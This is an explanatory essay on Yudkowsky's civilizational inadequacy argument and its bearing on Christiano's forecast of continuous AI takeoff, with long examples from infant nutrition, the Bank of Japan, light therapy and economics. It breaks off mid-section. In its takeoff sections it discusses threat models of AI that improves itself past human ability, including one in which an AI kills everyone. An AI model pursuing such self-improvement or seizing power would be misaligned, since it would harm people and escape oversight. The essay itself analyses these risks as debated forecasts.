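# The civilizational inadequacy argument against trusting markets to find AI breakthroughs

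## What the argument claims and what it is used against

Civilizational inadequacy is the thesis that institutions often fail to take large, knowable gains, even when the stakes are very high. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He applies it to medicine and central banking, and uses it against the forecast that artificial intelligence will improve without large jumps. Defenders of the forecast argue that so many well-funded teams are looking for improvements that no single team will find a very big one that the others have missed. Its main defender is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

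Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in September 2021. Suppose that a particular line of research leads to AI that can outdo people at nearly everything, including research. Yudkowsky thinks one group could well spend $1 billion on that line before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he suggests that Christiano's view rules this out, and Christiano agrees that he predicts it won't happen, given some workable definition of the technology. Christiano would be surprised by a very high return relative to spending. He is not much troubled if people spend $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then go from nothing to $1 billion a year, but he calls spending $1 billion and getting back $100 billion a year "the crazy part".

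Most of that first billion would go on computing, because of how people build AI today. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To train one, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and calculate whether raising or lowering each number slightly would reduce the error. They adjust all the numbers accordingly and repeat the process over an enormous quantity of examples. A bigger network trained for longer usually does better, so a team with a good method and a lot of money can make a lot of progress quickly. Researchers measure that progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way, such as a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. They can use these to compare this year's systems with last year's.

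### The continuity argument

Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay called "Takeoff speeds" and added to it in the later conversations. His claim is that slightly weaker AI, with nearly as much impact, will come before very powerful AI, because many funded teams are improving it. Laid out in steps, the continuity argument runs:

1. Very powerful AI would be worth an enormous amount, and so would AI slightly weaker than that.
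2. Large returns attract money and skilled people, so many teams will be searching for ways to improve AI.
3. Where many capable teams are searching, no large gain stays unfound for long. *(This is the step that the inadequacy argument denies.)*
4. So AI improves in many small steps, and nobody gets far ahead of everyone else by finding one big thing.

In the essay, Christiano argues from an investor's perspective. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and made enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to the six months before that. One group could therefore get there alone only if everyone else had passed up such profits at each earlier stage.

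Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the later conversations, gave a statistical reason for expecting small steps. In the exchange between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that in past technology, including computer science, a few ideas have not outweighed all the rest. When thousands or millions of people contribute, the law of large numbers works fairly well, so total progress is steady even though individual gains may be hard to foresee.

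Yudkowsky replies that step 3 assumes a wide range of powerful actors know which path leads to powerful AI and how profitable it will be, can act on that knowledge, and have already done so as early as was profitable. He objects that Christiano's future contains no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for true and discoverable things that few people yet know or believe. He compares that future to a planet where, unlike on Earth, mRNA vaccine factories were ready when Covid-19 appeared because investors had worked out in advance what fast vaccines would be worth. He blames failures like Earth's on decision-makers who gain nothing by doing better, on knowledge that does not reach the people who could use it, and on arrangements that nobody can leave by acting alone.

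Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI forecasting at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that progress might be smooth if everyone were investigating the right lines of research, but that powerful AI would then have arrived far sooner. Yudkowsky only partly accepted this paraphrase, telling her he could imagine writing such a reply if he were arguing on somebody else's terms. The inadequacy argument removes a reason to expect smooth progress, but his reasons for expecting a jump lie elsewhere, above all in human evolution, where a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to spaceships.

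Step 3 can also fail with nobody at fault. In the discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, pointed out that even a market that makes perfect use of everything known can miss a fact of physics that no one has discovered. This objection is separate from inadequacy, which concerns gains that somebody could have known about.

The continuity argument also doesn't rest on step 3 alone. Christiano told the same group that he holds two beliefs, either of which would support his case. The first is that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he calls a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that bigger returns draw more people, which he calls a slightly weaker fact about sociology. The inadequacy argument challenges the second belief. Someone who thought every research funder was foolish could still doubt that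 a small team with one good idea would get very far, because one good idea is rarely enough.

In a conversation a week after the first, published by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that he shares some of the background view about "insane inefficiency", though Yudkowsky holds it far more strongly, and that he still expects powerful AI to be a gigantic project. The two therefore disagree about how much available profit institutions will fail to pursue, and for how long, when the sums get very large.

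### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is a jump on a stated measure equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score on a benchmark has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, the jump equals ten years of progress.

Whether progress looks continuous depends on the measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was a sudden break in how high a powered machine could fly. Cotra, speaking for Christiano, answered that almost nobody had been trying to improve that number. The continuity argument covers measures that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of carrying a passenger a mile, which the first aeroplane did not change. Aircraft mattered to the travel industry only after decades of further investment.

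Yudkowsky distrusts this move because with hindsight someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his worry with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while people can measure it only vaguely. The steady growth rate would have reassured nobody, because a minor journal prints a paper about the AI in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

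Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about precursors, which are earlier systems that use most of the same technique as a breakthrough and can be compared with it. Yudkowsky grants that powerful AI will have precursors, as nearly everything does, but he denies that 95% of the technique brings anything like 95% of the effect. He says that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before it. Christiano replies that he has no strong view about shared technique. He claims that for anything the decisive system does, some earlier system could do practically the same thing, only less well. A fair test therefore has to compare the systems' performance, because similarity between their designs is little evidence for either position.

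The last term, crowdedness, is how much money and skilled labour already goes into a problem. Christiano expects large jumps in areas where few people work, and says these areas are usually neglected because they are unimportant. As a problem becomes valuable, more people work on it, the easy gains are used up, and progress becomes steadier. By this reasoning, a jump is evidence against him only if it happens in a crowded and lucrative part of AI.

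AI as a whole is crowded now. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, hundreds of AI startups have raised $100 million or more. But the definition is about a particular problem, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on the word "particular". A trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the decisive prototype is developed outside it, just as the money the world spent on travelling machines in general did not go to the Wright brothers. The $1 billion question is about spending on the one path that works, which can't be determined from the industry's total. That path is also hard to identify in advance, so crowdedness is much easier to judge after a breakthrough than before it.

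### Fast progress can be continuous

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual name for Christiano's view, "slow takeoff", is misleading. In "Takeoff speeds" he predicts that world output will double within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year, doubling about every twenty-five years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Yudkowsky expects no such interval, because in his main scenario growth stays near its ordinary rate until an AI kills everyone.

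Christiano also sketched how AI progress might speed up. While people do the research, AI output doubles once a year. Once AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months and the one after that takes three. If the times kept halving, five doublings would fit within twelve months and multiply output by thirty-two. Even then, each system would be only modestly better than the one before it.

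He has another reason for thinking that the change cannot begin at full speed. Imagine an AI that could improve itself from roughly human level to overwhelming power in a day. On his view, a system built years earlier could have made the same climb in a month, and so would have made it first. AI would therefore be only about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them. Yudkowsky answers with an example from nuclear physics. The chain reaction in a pile of uranium dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. A tiny, continuous change in the pile can thus make an enormous change in its output, and Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold.

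His objection would hold even if every research funder were perfectly rational. Someone could accept it and reject the inadequacy argument, or the other way round.

### From 2008 to 2021

The dispute goes back to at least 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventors adding many improvements over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on what counts as the start.

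In his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky reviewed the historical analogies and found that they supported contradictory conclusions. He proposed reasoning about the mechanism instead. He observed that human engineers had been doubling the density of computer chips about every year and a half, and he saw no reason for that interval to stay the same if the designers thought a million times faster.

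The inadequacy theory developed alongside this debate. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) asked when a person can expect to spot a system's failures and profit from them, whether in eBay bargains or in science. Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" followed in February 2018, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding new ones. In the conversations of late 2021, Yudkowsky connected the two, writing that anyone who had read *Inadequate Equilibria* should recognise that "Takeoff speeds" describes a better-run planet than ours.

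### How much warning society would get

If Christiano is right, people will see very powerful AI coming. As Astral Codex Ten explains, researchers could test systems slightly below human ability, and governments would have time to act. Many companies and states would be competing at about the same level, so no single group would control the outcome and policy work would be very valuable. If the change is sudden, conventional opinion may still place it thirty years away when it starts. Researchers would need to finish their safety methods beforehand, without having tested them on anything similar, and whoever had the first system would decide nearly everything. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

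Inadequacy also matters here because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Christiano wrote in 2018 that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the pandemic. In September 2021, with Covid-19 still spreading, the FDA was still working at a leisurely pace, and the rich countries, having got most of their own vaccines, were not rushing to build more factories.

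## How institutions miss large gains: newborn nutrition and the Bank of Japan

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky gives the short-term pricing of large companies' shares as an example of a field where an outsider can almost never know better than the professionals. Investment firms pay physicists a great deal to look for errors in these prices, and it soon becomes clear whether the physicists were right. Anyone who spots a mistake can trade on it without asking permission, and the trading corrects the price. In most other fields at least one of these conditions fails, and Yudkowsky's theory of civilizational inadequacy is about what happens then.

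### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

A price or an estimate is efficient if an outside observer cannot predict its errors. It may still be wrong or move sharply. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = $0, so on average nobody gains by buying the share or betting against it. Efficiency also depends on what the observer knows. Microsoft's share price may be efficient for an ordinary investor and predictable for an executive who has seen the next quarter's results.

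A system is inexploitable if no individual can profit from its errors, even visible ones. In Yudkowsky's example of a housing boom, an imaginary town has 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 bidders who think prices can only rise. Another 10,000 people, all fund managers, can see that the local oil business may fail and bring prices down. If houses were shares, the managers would borrow some, sell them at today's price and buy them back later for less. This short selling would push the price down immediately. Houses can't be sold short, so the managers can only stay out, and the optimists keep setting the price. But any manager could buy a house priced far too low, so the town can have many overpriced houses but very few bargains.

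Fees and rules can also stop traders from correcting a wrong price. At one point in the 2016 US presidential election, a share that paid $1 if Clinton won cost 60 cents at PredictIt, a betting market open to Americans. At BetFair, a bigger international market, the equivalent bet on Trump cost 20 cents. Someone who bought both would have paid 80 cents for a nearly certain dollar, a return of 25%. But Americans could not legally use BetFair, and PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and limited each bet to $850. Yudkowsky calculated that he could expect little more than $30 after tax from buying Clinton shares, so he didn't buy any.

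A system is adequate if it has already taken the large gains toward its goal that take few resources. Yudkowsky states this as a rate, so a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if there is no obvious, unused way to save that many people for that money. Calling a system inadequate therefore requires two units, such as lives and dollars, and an exchange rate between them, while calling it inexploitable requires only one, the thing that an individual wants more of.

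A system can be badly inadequate and still inexploitable. Yudkowsky shows how with a simplified model of academic research, in which every project needs a researcher to do it and a grant-maker to pay for it:

1. Researchers compete for citations. Somebody will take on any visible project that brings in two citations per day of work.
2. Grant-makers are benevolent, and will fund anything that buys a year of healthy life for $100.
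3. One possible project would buy 1,000 years of healthy life per dollar but would earn hardly any citations, so nobody does it.
4. This failure is fragile. A single researcher who cares more about lives than citations will find the money waiting.
5. Now suppose that the grant-makers compete for prestige, and the project brings them none. The altruistic researcher can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. Both sides would have to change together.

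Everyone in the model is working as hard as before. They compete for citations, prestige and money, and a newcomer cannot win any of those by offering to save lives.

Yudkowsky therefore warns against what he calls the Free Energy Fallacy, where "free energy" means gains that someone could simply take. People commit it when they see an institution doing its official job badly and conclude that they could take over by doing the job well. If an institution is supposed to cook omelettes but makes terrible ones, a better cook will probably still fail there, because the staff are competing over something else and have no time or money to spare for him. Yudkowsky guesses that 99 of 100 ideas for doing something better than existing companies will make no money, even when the idea really is better. He also warns that anyone who looks for dysfunction will find it, as in the financial system, which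 has plenty even though people cannot double their money by trading the shares of large companies.

### Three causes

Many decisions fall to people who gain little by getting them right. A scientist who repeats someone else's small experiment on a large scale may help patients greatly, but journals and hiring committees reward the original discoverer. Hospitals were also slow to deal with infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into large veins. By Yudkowsky's figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, and hospitals that enforced a five-item checklist, which included hand-washing, had cut infections by at least half. When he looked again in 2015, precautions of this kind had spread and infections had fallen by 43% nationally. Carl Shulman pointed out that a 2010 law, the Affordable Care Act, had tied federal payments to hospitals' progress on these infections.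 The risk of losing money was probably one reason hospitals adopted the known precautions faster.

In other cases, someone has the necessary knowledge but cannot pass it on credibly. Economists usually explain this with used cars. A seller will say his car is sound whether it is or not. If sound cars are worth $10,000 and wary buyers offer only $8,000, the owners of sound cars stop selling. The cars left on the market are worse on average, so buyers offer even less. Yudkowsky thinks public attention works much the same way. So many people demand it for so many causes that someone with a true and urgent warning sounds like all the others.

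Yudkowsky gives most weight to what game theorists call Nash equilibria, stable arrangements in which no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Everyone might prefer a different equilibrium but be unable to get there one at a time. For example, buyers and sellers each use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the other group is there, so the first person to move to a better site would find no one to trade with.

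In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a later chapter, Yudkowsky applies the idea to venture capital. A new company raises money in several rounds, and it usually fails if it misses one before it is profitable. Suppose investors are widely thought to believe that good founders have red hair. An early investor who knows this is nonsense still loses money by backing a blonde founder, because the next investors will refuse her. They may also know it is nonsense and refuse only because they expect later investors to refuse. The belief can therefore determine who gets funded even if nobody holds it, though it no longer affects a company that can fund itself.

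These traps are not always permanent. Yudkowsky argues that no hospital wants to be the first to publish its death rates, since the numbers would frighten patients who had nothing to compare them with. But by the time he wrote, the US government had been publishing comparisons of hospitals for several years. Many scientists had also organised in their spare time against weak statistical methods in their own fields, before any large funder supported them. So we can't tell how long an arrangement will last just because nobody can easily leave it on their own.

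### Feeding infants through a vein

Yudkowsky's fullest example involves all three causes. Infants with short bowel syndrome have too little working intestine to digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein until the gut grows and heals. He says that about a thousand infants are born with the condition in the United States each year, and that two-thirds of them develop liver disease linked to the feeding.

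The feed's designers matched the proportions of fat, protein and carbohydrate in breast milk, and from 1961 they used soybean oil for the fat. But the body uses different fats for different things, and it particularly needs an omega-3 fat called DHA as a building material. Soybean oil supplies only a precursor of DHA, which the body converts inefficiently. Omega-6 fats use the same chemical pathway, and soybean oil contains so much omega-6 that little of the precursor is converted. According to a popular health book that Yudkowsky quotes, 30% of the infants fed on soybean oil died by the age of four.

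The alternative was Omegaven, a fat emulsion made from fish oil. The same book describes a trial in infants who had already developed liver damage on soybean oil. Of the 42 who received fish oil, three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. In total, about 10% of the fish oil group died or needed a transplant, compared with about 37% of the soybean oil group.

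In 2012, however, Boston Children's Hospital was the only US hospital that could provide the fish-oil feed, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. Then the only manufacturer approved to supply fat for these feeds in the US left the market. For a year or two patients got feeds with no fat, which is worse and can kill adults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then let hospitals import feeds from Europe. By 2016 a doctor could apply for an emergency permit to give Omegaven to a child whose liver was already damaged.

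Yudkowsky goes through the people who might have put this right sooner and explains why each did not:

- Doctors who used an unapproved formula risked their jobs, and hospitals that kept them on risked lawsuits.
- Researchers would have needed a large, expensive trial to convince the profession, and would have got little credit for confirming other people's results.
- Companies faced the cost and delay of FDA approval, which is especially hard to justify for a substance that a company cannot patent.
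- Politicians gain little from reforming a regulator when journalists don't treat the subject as serious.
- Campaigners had a story about competing chemical pathways, with no villain in it, and had to get it heard above every other cause.

He also considers the simpler explanation that parents don't care very much about newborns, but rejects it because some parents drove for hours every month to collect Omegaven from Boston. Europe had already approved the product, as he acknowledges. European regulators had the same science to go on, so the failure lay in American rules and institutions.

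The FDA approved Omegaven in July 2018, eight months after MIRI (2017), Yudkowsky's institute, began posting the book online. The approval covers only children who already have the liver disease. The FDA relied on two single-hospital studies that compared children on Omegaven with earlier patients on soybean oil. According to the FDA's label, nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the disease, or that its ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 fats is what helps. The earlier patients had also generally received more fat per day, so part of the improvement may have come from the lower dose. Nehra and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of 2 Intravenous Lipid Emulsions*, tried to test prevention by randomly assigning infants to one oil or the other at the same low dose. They stopped after enrolling 19 infants because so few in either group were becoming ill.

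The approval supports Yudkowsky's practical claim that American infants with damaged livers should have had easier access to Omegaven. His chemical explanation for why it works is still unproven. If dose matters a good deal, hospitals also overlooked a cheaper option than fish oil, which was to give less soybean oil.

The market was also tiny, at about a thousand infants a year, so no company could have made much money from it. Even someone who trusts competition to find large profits would expect slow progress here.

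### The Bank of Japan

Small stakes cannot explain Yudkowsky's other large example, Japan's monetary policy, which he believed had cost the country trillions of dollars in real growth. In a draft paper he called the policy "utterly deranged" because he thought the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank, was creating too little money. Too little money can reduce growth by pushing prices down while wages stay the same. Each worker then costs more relative to the value of what he produces, so firms hire fewer people and make less.

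A friend of Yudkowsky's objected that Japan had an ageing population, heavy regulation and few women in work, any of which might explain its slump, and asked how someone outside economics could be so sure. Yudkowsky replied that he had followed a dispute among economists and sided with Scott Sumner, a professor who blogged about monetary policy, rather than working out the right policy himself. He thinks picking the right expert takes far less skill than being one. Sumner's view had other respectable supporters, including Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US central bank.

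The theory also gave Yudkowsky no reason to expect that someone would already have corrected such a mistake. Only the Bank could decide how much money to create, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. Traders who thought the policy was bad had already pushed down the price of Japanese shares, so an outsider who agreed with them could not profit from the error or correct it.

Shinzo Abe, who had campaigned on monetary policy, became prime minister in December 2012 and put heavy pressure on the Bank. In April 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank promised to reach 2% inflation within two years. It bought huge quantities of government bonds with newly created money. Hausman and Wieland (2015) record that the monetary base, which is cash plus the deposits that banks hold at the central bank, grew from 25% of GDP at the end of 2012 to 57% in early 2015. Yudkowsky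 wrote that inflation-adjusted output, which had been trending downward, grew by 2.3% immediately after the policy changed. He took this to show how far below capacity Japan's economy had been operating for lack of money.

Matthew Barnett, who then worked on AI forecasting, checked Yudkowsky's account against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). He found that real output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, nor much effect on unemployment. Inflation stayed below the 2% target until 2022, except for a jump in April 2014 that he attributes to a sales tax rise. Barnett doesn't think the Bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement between himself and Sumner. He objects that Yudkowsky got the facts wrong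 in a case Yudkowsky had repeatedly used as evidence that he could know better than the experts.

Some readers defended Yudkowsky on the grounds that Japan had never fully tried the policy he recommended, which was to create enough new money to raise inflation and keep it up. On this view, his prediction depended on a condition that was never met, and his mistake was to count it as a success. Critics answered that even a half-measure should have had a large, visible effect if the old policy had been costing trillions. The defence may save Sumner's economics, but it makes the story much less useful as evidence, because an untested prediction cannot show that Yudkowsky was right and the Bank wrong.

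The Bank of Japan committed to doubling the monetary base, as *Abenomics at the Brookings Institution* (2014) correctly states. Yudkowsky wrote that it aimed to double the money supply, which includes the money people keep in ordinary bank accounts. Commercial banks can leave new base money in their accounts at the central bank, where it does little for shoppers or employers. Saito (2020), in *Public Bonds as Money Substitutes at Near-Zero Interest Rates*, reports that these deposits rose from 6.2 trillion yen to 393.9 trillion between 1999 and 2018, while consumer prices hardly moved. He argues that when interest rates are near zero, people and banks lose almost nothing by holding money, so they will hold nearly any amount of it. If he is right, creating still more might not have helped, though he describes his model as a bold departure from conventional economics.

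Economists find that the policy had some effect. Hausman and Wieland (2014), in *Abenomics*, estimated that Abe's whole programme, which also included government spending, added between 0.9 and 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2013, with monetary policy accounting for up to one point. In *Abenomics: An Update* (2015), they were less impressed, judging the effects on the real economy modest even though the yen had kept weakening and share prices had kept rising. Investors and forecasters still expected inflation to be half a point to a point below the target. Hausman and Wieland thought this was largely because people didn't quite believe the Bank would reach it.

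Others had also expected more. In Equitable Growth's *What Does the Failure of the Situation to Develop Necessarily to Abenomics' Advantage Mean for Macroeconomics?*, an economist recalls predicting that the announcement would end deflation, raise asset prices, bring inflation up to target and start a strong recovery, but only the first two happened.

In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its own policy. Leika Kihara of Reuters reported its estimate that the stimulus had raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024) reported that the Bank conceded the stimulus had been too weak to anchor inflation at 2%. The Bank still judged the overall effect to have been positive so far. Economists quoted in Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) complained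 that the Bank had not properly analysed the side effects.

Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so a gain of 1.3% to 1.8% is worth about $65 billion to $90 billion a year. At that rate, it would take more than a decade to reach $1 trillion. Yudkowsky's figure of "trillions" would require either decades of losses or a remedy much stronger than the one Japan tried. Japan's earlier record was also not as bad as he implied. A reader of *Inadequacy and Modesty* pointed out that from 1992 to 2007 output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and that unemployment never went above 5.6%.

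Yudkowsky was probably right that the Bank of Japan should have created more money, but the evidence doesn't support the size of the loss he claimed. The evidence better supports his account of the incentives. The Bank changed course when an election brought in a government determined to make it do so, and no trader could have forced the change by betting that the policy was wrong.

### One hundred and thirty light bulbs

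Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment, a lightbox, did not help her, but a trip to sunny Chile did. He decided she needed more light, could find no published test of the idea, and hung about 130 LED bulbs around their home for roughly $600. Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015. The next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights, they were only partly relieved.

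Yudkowsky estimated that if the treatment worked for people who don't respond to lightboxes, it could help some nine million Americans for about $1,000 each. He thought that perhaps no researcher had ever tried it, though a sceptic would say that if a gain that size were real, somebody would already be selling it. He said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others. A result from a single patient who knows what treatment she is getting is weak evidence, especially in depression.

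*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler et al., 2022) later reported a small randomised trial. For four weeks, 62 patients either spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or sat in front of a standard lightbox for half an hour a day. Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, patients with more light tended to improve more, so stronger lamps might still do better. The trial also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's original question, which was about people who had already tried a lightbox without success. But its results show no sign of a large general benefit that medicine had overlooked.

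### By what standard, and how often?

Yudkowsky's definition of inadequacy includes a rate, such as lives saved per dollar, but he tends to omit the rate when he calls a whole civilization inadequate. In the chapters on infant nutrition, a visitor from a much better-run planet keeps asking why people on Earth don't just fix things. Any real society will look bad beside an imaginary one whose people are wiser and cooperate easily, and the same comparison would make humanity inadequate for not inventing the computer in the Middle Ages.

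It is fairer to judge an institution against what a workable alternative could have achieved with the knowledge of the time, taking into account any harm the alternative would have done. Governments make central banks independent so that politicians cannot print money before an election, but that independence also lets a bank persist with a bad policy. Letting politicians correct the Bank of Japan more quickly might have done more harm in other years. The infant case is stronger by this standard because Omegaven was already approved in Europe, which provides a real comparison.

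The other difficulty is that we can't infer how common failure is from a few striking examples. Yudkowsky himself calls both the Japanese example and the lamps "cherry-picked". To estimate a rate, someone would have to list apparent missed gains before knowing how they turned out, then count how many were real. Yudkowsky does report some judgements he got wrong. He endorsed a theory of obesity that he now regards as badly wrong, and designed a diet drink that failed to control his weight. He bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and lost. The friend who had questioned him about Japan also won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky doesn't say how many such judgements he has made, so readers can't work out a success rate.

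He advises people to keep their expectations of success modest. He thinks a person might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge of some subject between zero and two times in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, someone might combine existing but neglected ideas to beat the best available option for a problem of their own. These are guesses about what one person can do, so they are little help in estimating how often a hundred well-funded teams will all miss the same thing.

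The examples are also unrepresentative of AI research because both involve a gatekeeper. The FDA could stop hospitals from using fish oil, and only the Bank of Japan could change Japanese monetary policy. Yudkowsky himself says share prices are so reliable partly because nobody can stop others from correcting them. AI research is closer to the stock market in this respect, since a team can try a new training method on a small network without anyone's permission. Anyone could also have tried brighter lamps, and the later trial found no large missed gain. To apply his theory to AI, Yudkowsky therefore has to rely on causes that work without a gatekeeper, such as researchers who choose projects for the publications they will bring, or investors who back only what they expect other investors to back.

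## Why economists expect large unexploited gains to be rare, and a test in Indian textile mills

In an old joke among economists, a young professor reaches down for a $100 bill on the pavement. His senior colleague stops him, explaining that if the bill were real, somebody would already have picked it up. The economist Mancur Olson thought that much of modern economics rested on the same idea. His paper *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk* (1996) traced it from the theory of share prices to the theory of unemployment.

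The senior professor is confident because if firms passed up a large profit, someone else would take it. Suppose a hundred mills weave the same cloth at a cost of $10 a metre and sell it for $10.50, and a better way of running the looms would cut the cost to $8. A mill that adopts it can charge $10, take its rivals' customers and make four times as much on each metre. The rivals then have to copy the method or lose their business. If none of the existing mills adopts it, an outsider can build a new one that does. And if an owner won't change, somebody who knows the method can buy the mill at a price that reflects its poor profits, adopt the method and keep the extra profit.

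So the argument doesn't require managers to be clever. Imitation, entry or takeover can end the waste, and one person who sees the gain and is free to act can start the process. Christiano's continuity argument applies this reasoning to AI, where no gatekeeper blocks newcomers.

### Someone has to pay for the search

Bills disappear from pavements only because some people look for them, despite the senior professor's advice. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made this point precise in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If share prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting it. They concluded that when information is costly, prices must stay wrong by enough to repay the people who study them. If it costs a fund $1 million a year to study a company,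 and the errors in the share price are worth $5 million, the first fund to look makes $4 million. More funds follow, and their trading shrinks the errors until each fund only just earns back its $1 million.

On this theory, the gains left in a well-searched field should be about as large as the cost of finding them. Large gains could therefore remain in AI, where a proper test of an idea can cost millions of dollars, but not the hundredfold yearly return that Christiano called crazy.

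The cost of finding something also includes the cost of the failures. Suppose a hundred teams each spend $10 million on a different idea, and one idea works and pays $1 billion. Together the teams have broken even, and none of them passed up an easy profit, yet the winner has made a hundred times its stake. A spectacular return therefore doesn't prove that a field was inadequate. Proving that requires showing that informed people could have known beforehand that the winning idea was underrated. The example also poses a problem for Christiano, because it shows that a field full of sensible investors can still produce a jump.

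### Research that rivals can copy

Economists have long expected firms to spend too little on some kinds of research. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that the benefits of basic research often go to people other than the firm that paid for it. If a project costs $10 million and is worth $50 million to the world, but only $6 million of that reaches the firm, a well-run firm will turn it down. Nelson thought that companies with many different products had more reason to do basic research, since they were more likely to have a use for a surprising result.

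Kenneth Arrow added, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), that knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they have heard it, and by then they have no need to pay. Patents solve only part of this problem. Research is also risky, and inventors can't easily insure against failure, because full insurance would remove much of their reason to succeed. Arrow also showed that a monopolist has less to gain from inventing a cheaper method than an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry, since the monopolist already profits from the old method.

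A research system like this is inadequate, because worthwhile projects go undone, but it is also inexploitable, because no firm would profit by doing them. In AI the problem should be worst for general ideas about how to train networks, since such an idea may fit into a few pages and people who know it can move to a competitor. A company can protect a finished network more easily, by keeping its adjustable numbers secret and charging people to use it. Competition therefore probably gives companies a better reason to build bigger networks or copy proven principles than to look for new ones.

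### Gains that whole countries leave untaken

Olson did not believe the senior professor. He looked for unclaimed gains at national borders, because people on either side may have similar land and skills but live under different laws. Income per person in the richest countries was more than twenty times that in the poorest. Either the poor countries lacked something they needed for production, or they were using what they had very badly.

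He considered what they might have lacked. Technology was cheap. Between 1973 and 1979, South Korea's payments for foreign know-how, even counting all the profits of foreign investors, came to less than 1.5% of the increase in its GDP. A shortage of land could not explain much either. Ireland's population fell from 5.4 million in 1821 to 3.5 million in 1986, while Great Britain's rose from 14.2 million to 55.1 million. The Irish ended up with far more land each, but their income per person was still only about five-eighths of the British level. The workers themselves did not seem unproductive. Immigrants who had just reached the United States from poor countries earned about 55% as much as Americans of the same age, sex and schooling, although average incomes in some of their home countries were a tenth or a fifth of the American level.

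Capital, such as machines and buildings, should earn more where it is scarce. Olson cites a calculation by the economist Robert Lucas that, if Indian and American workers were equally skilled, an extra dollar of capital should produce 58 times as much in India as in the United States. Investors should have rushed to send their money to India, but most of the world's capital stayed in rich countries. Olson concluded that bad policies and institutions were costing poor countries hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars a year.

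No investor could simply collect this money. A foreigner who built a factory might find that the courts would not enforce his contracts or that the government did not want him there. Olson's evidence therefore conflicts less with the economic argument about firms than it first appears to. People took the gains they could get on their own, often with great ingenuity, but the biggest gains required a change of policy.

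### Free consultants for Indian mills

Waste inside a firm is different, because the owner can end it and keep the gains without changing any law. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, tested whether large firms fail to take such gains. They worked with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai, which wove cotton cloth in 28 plants. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers. They had typically been in business for twenty years.

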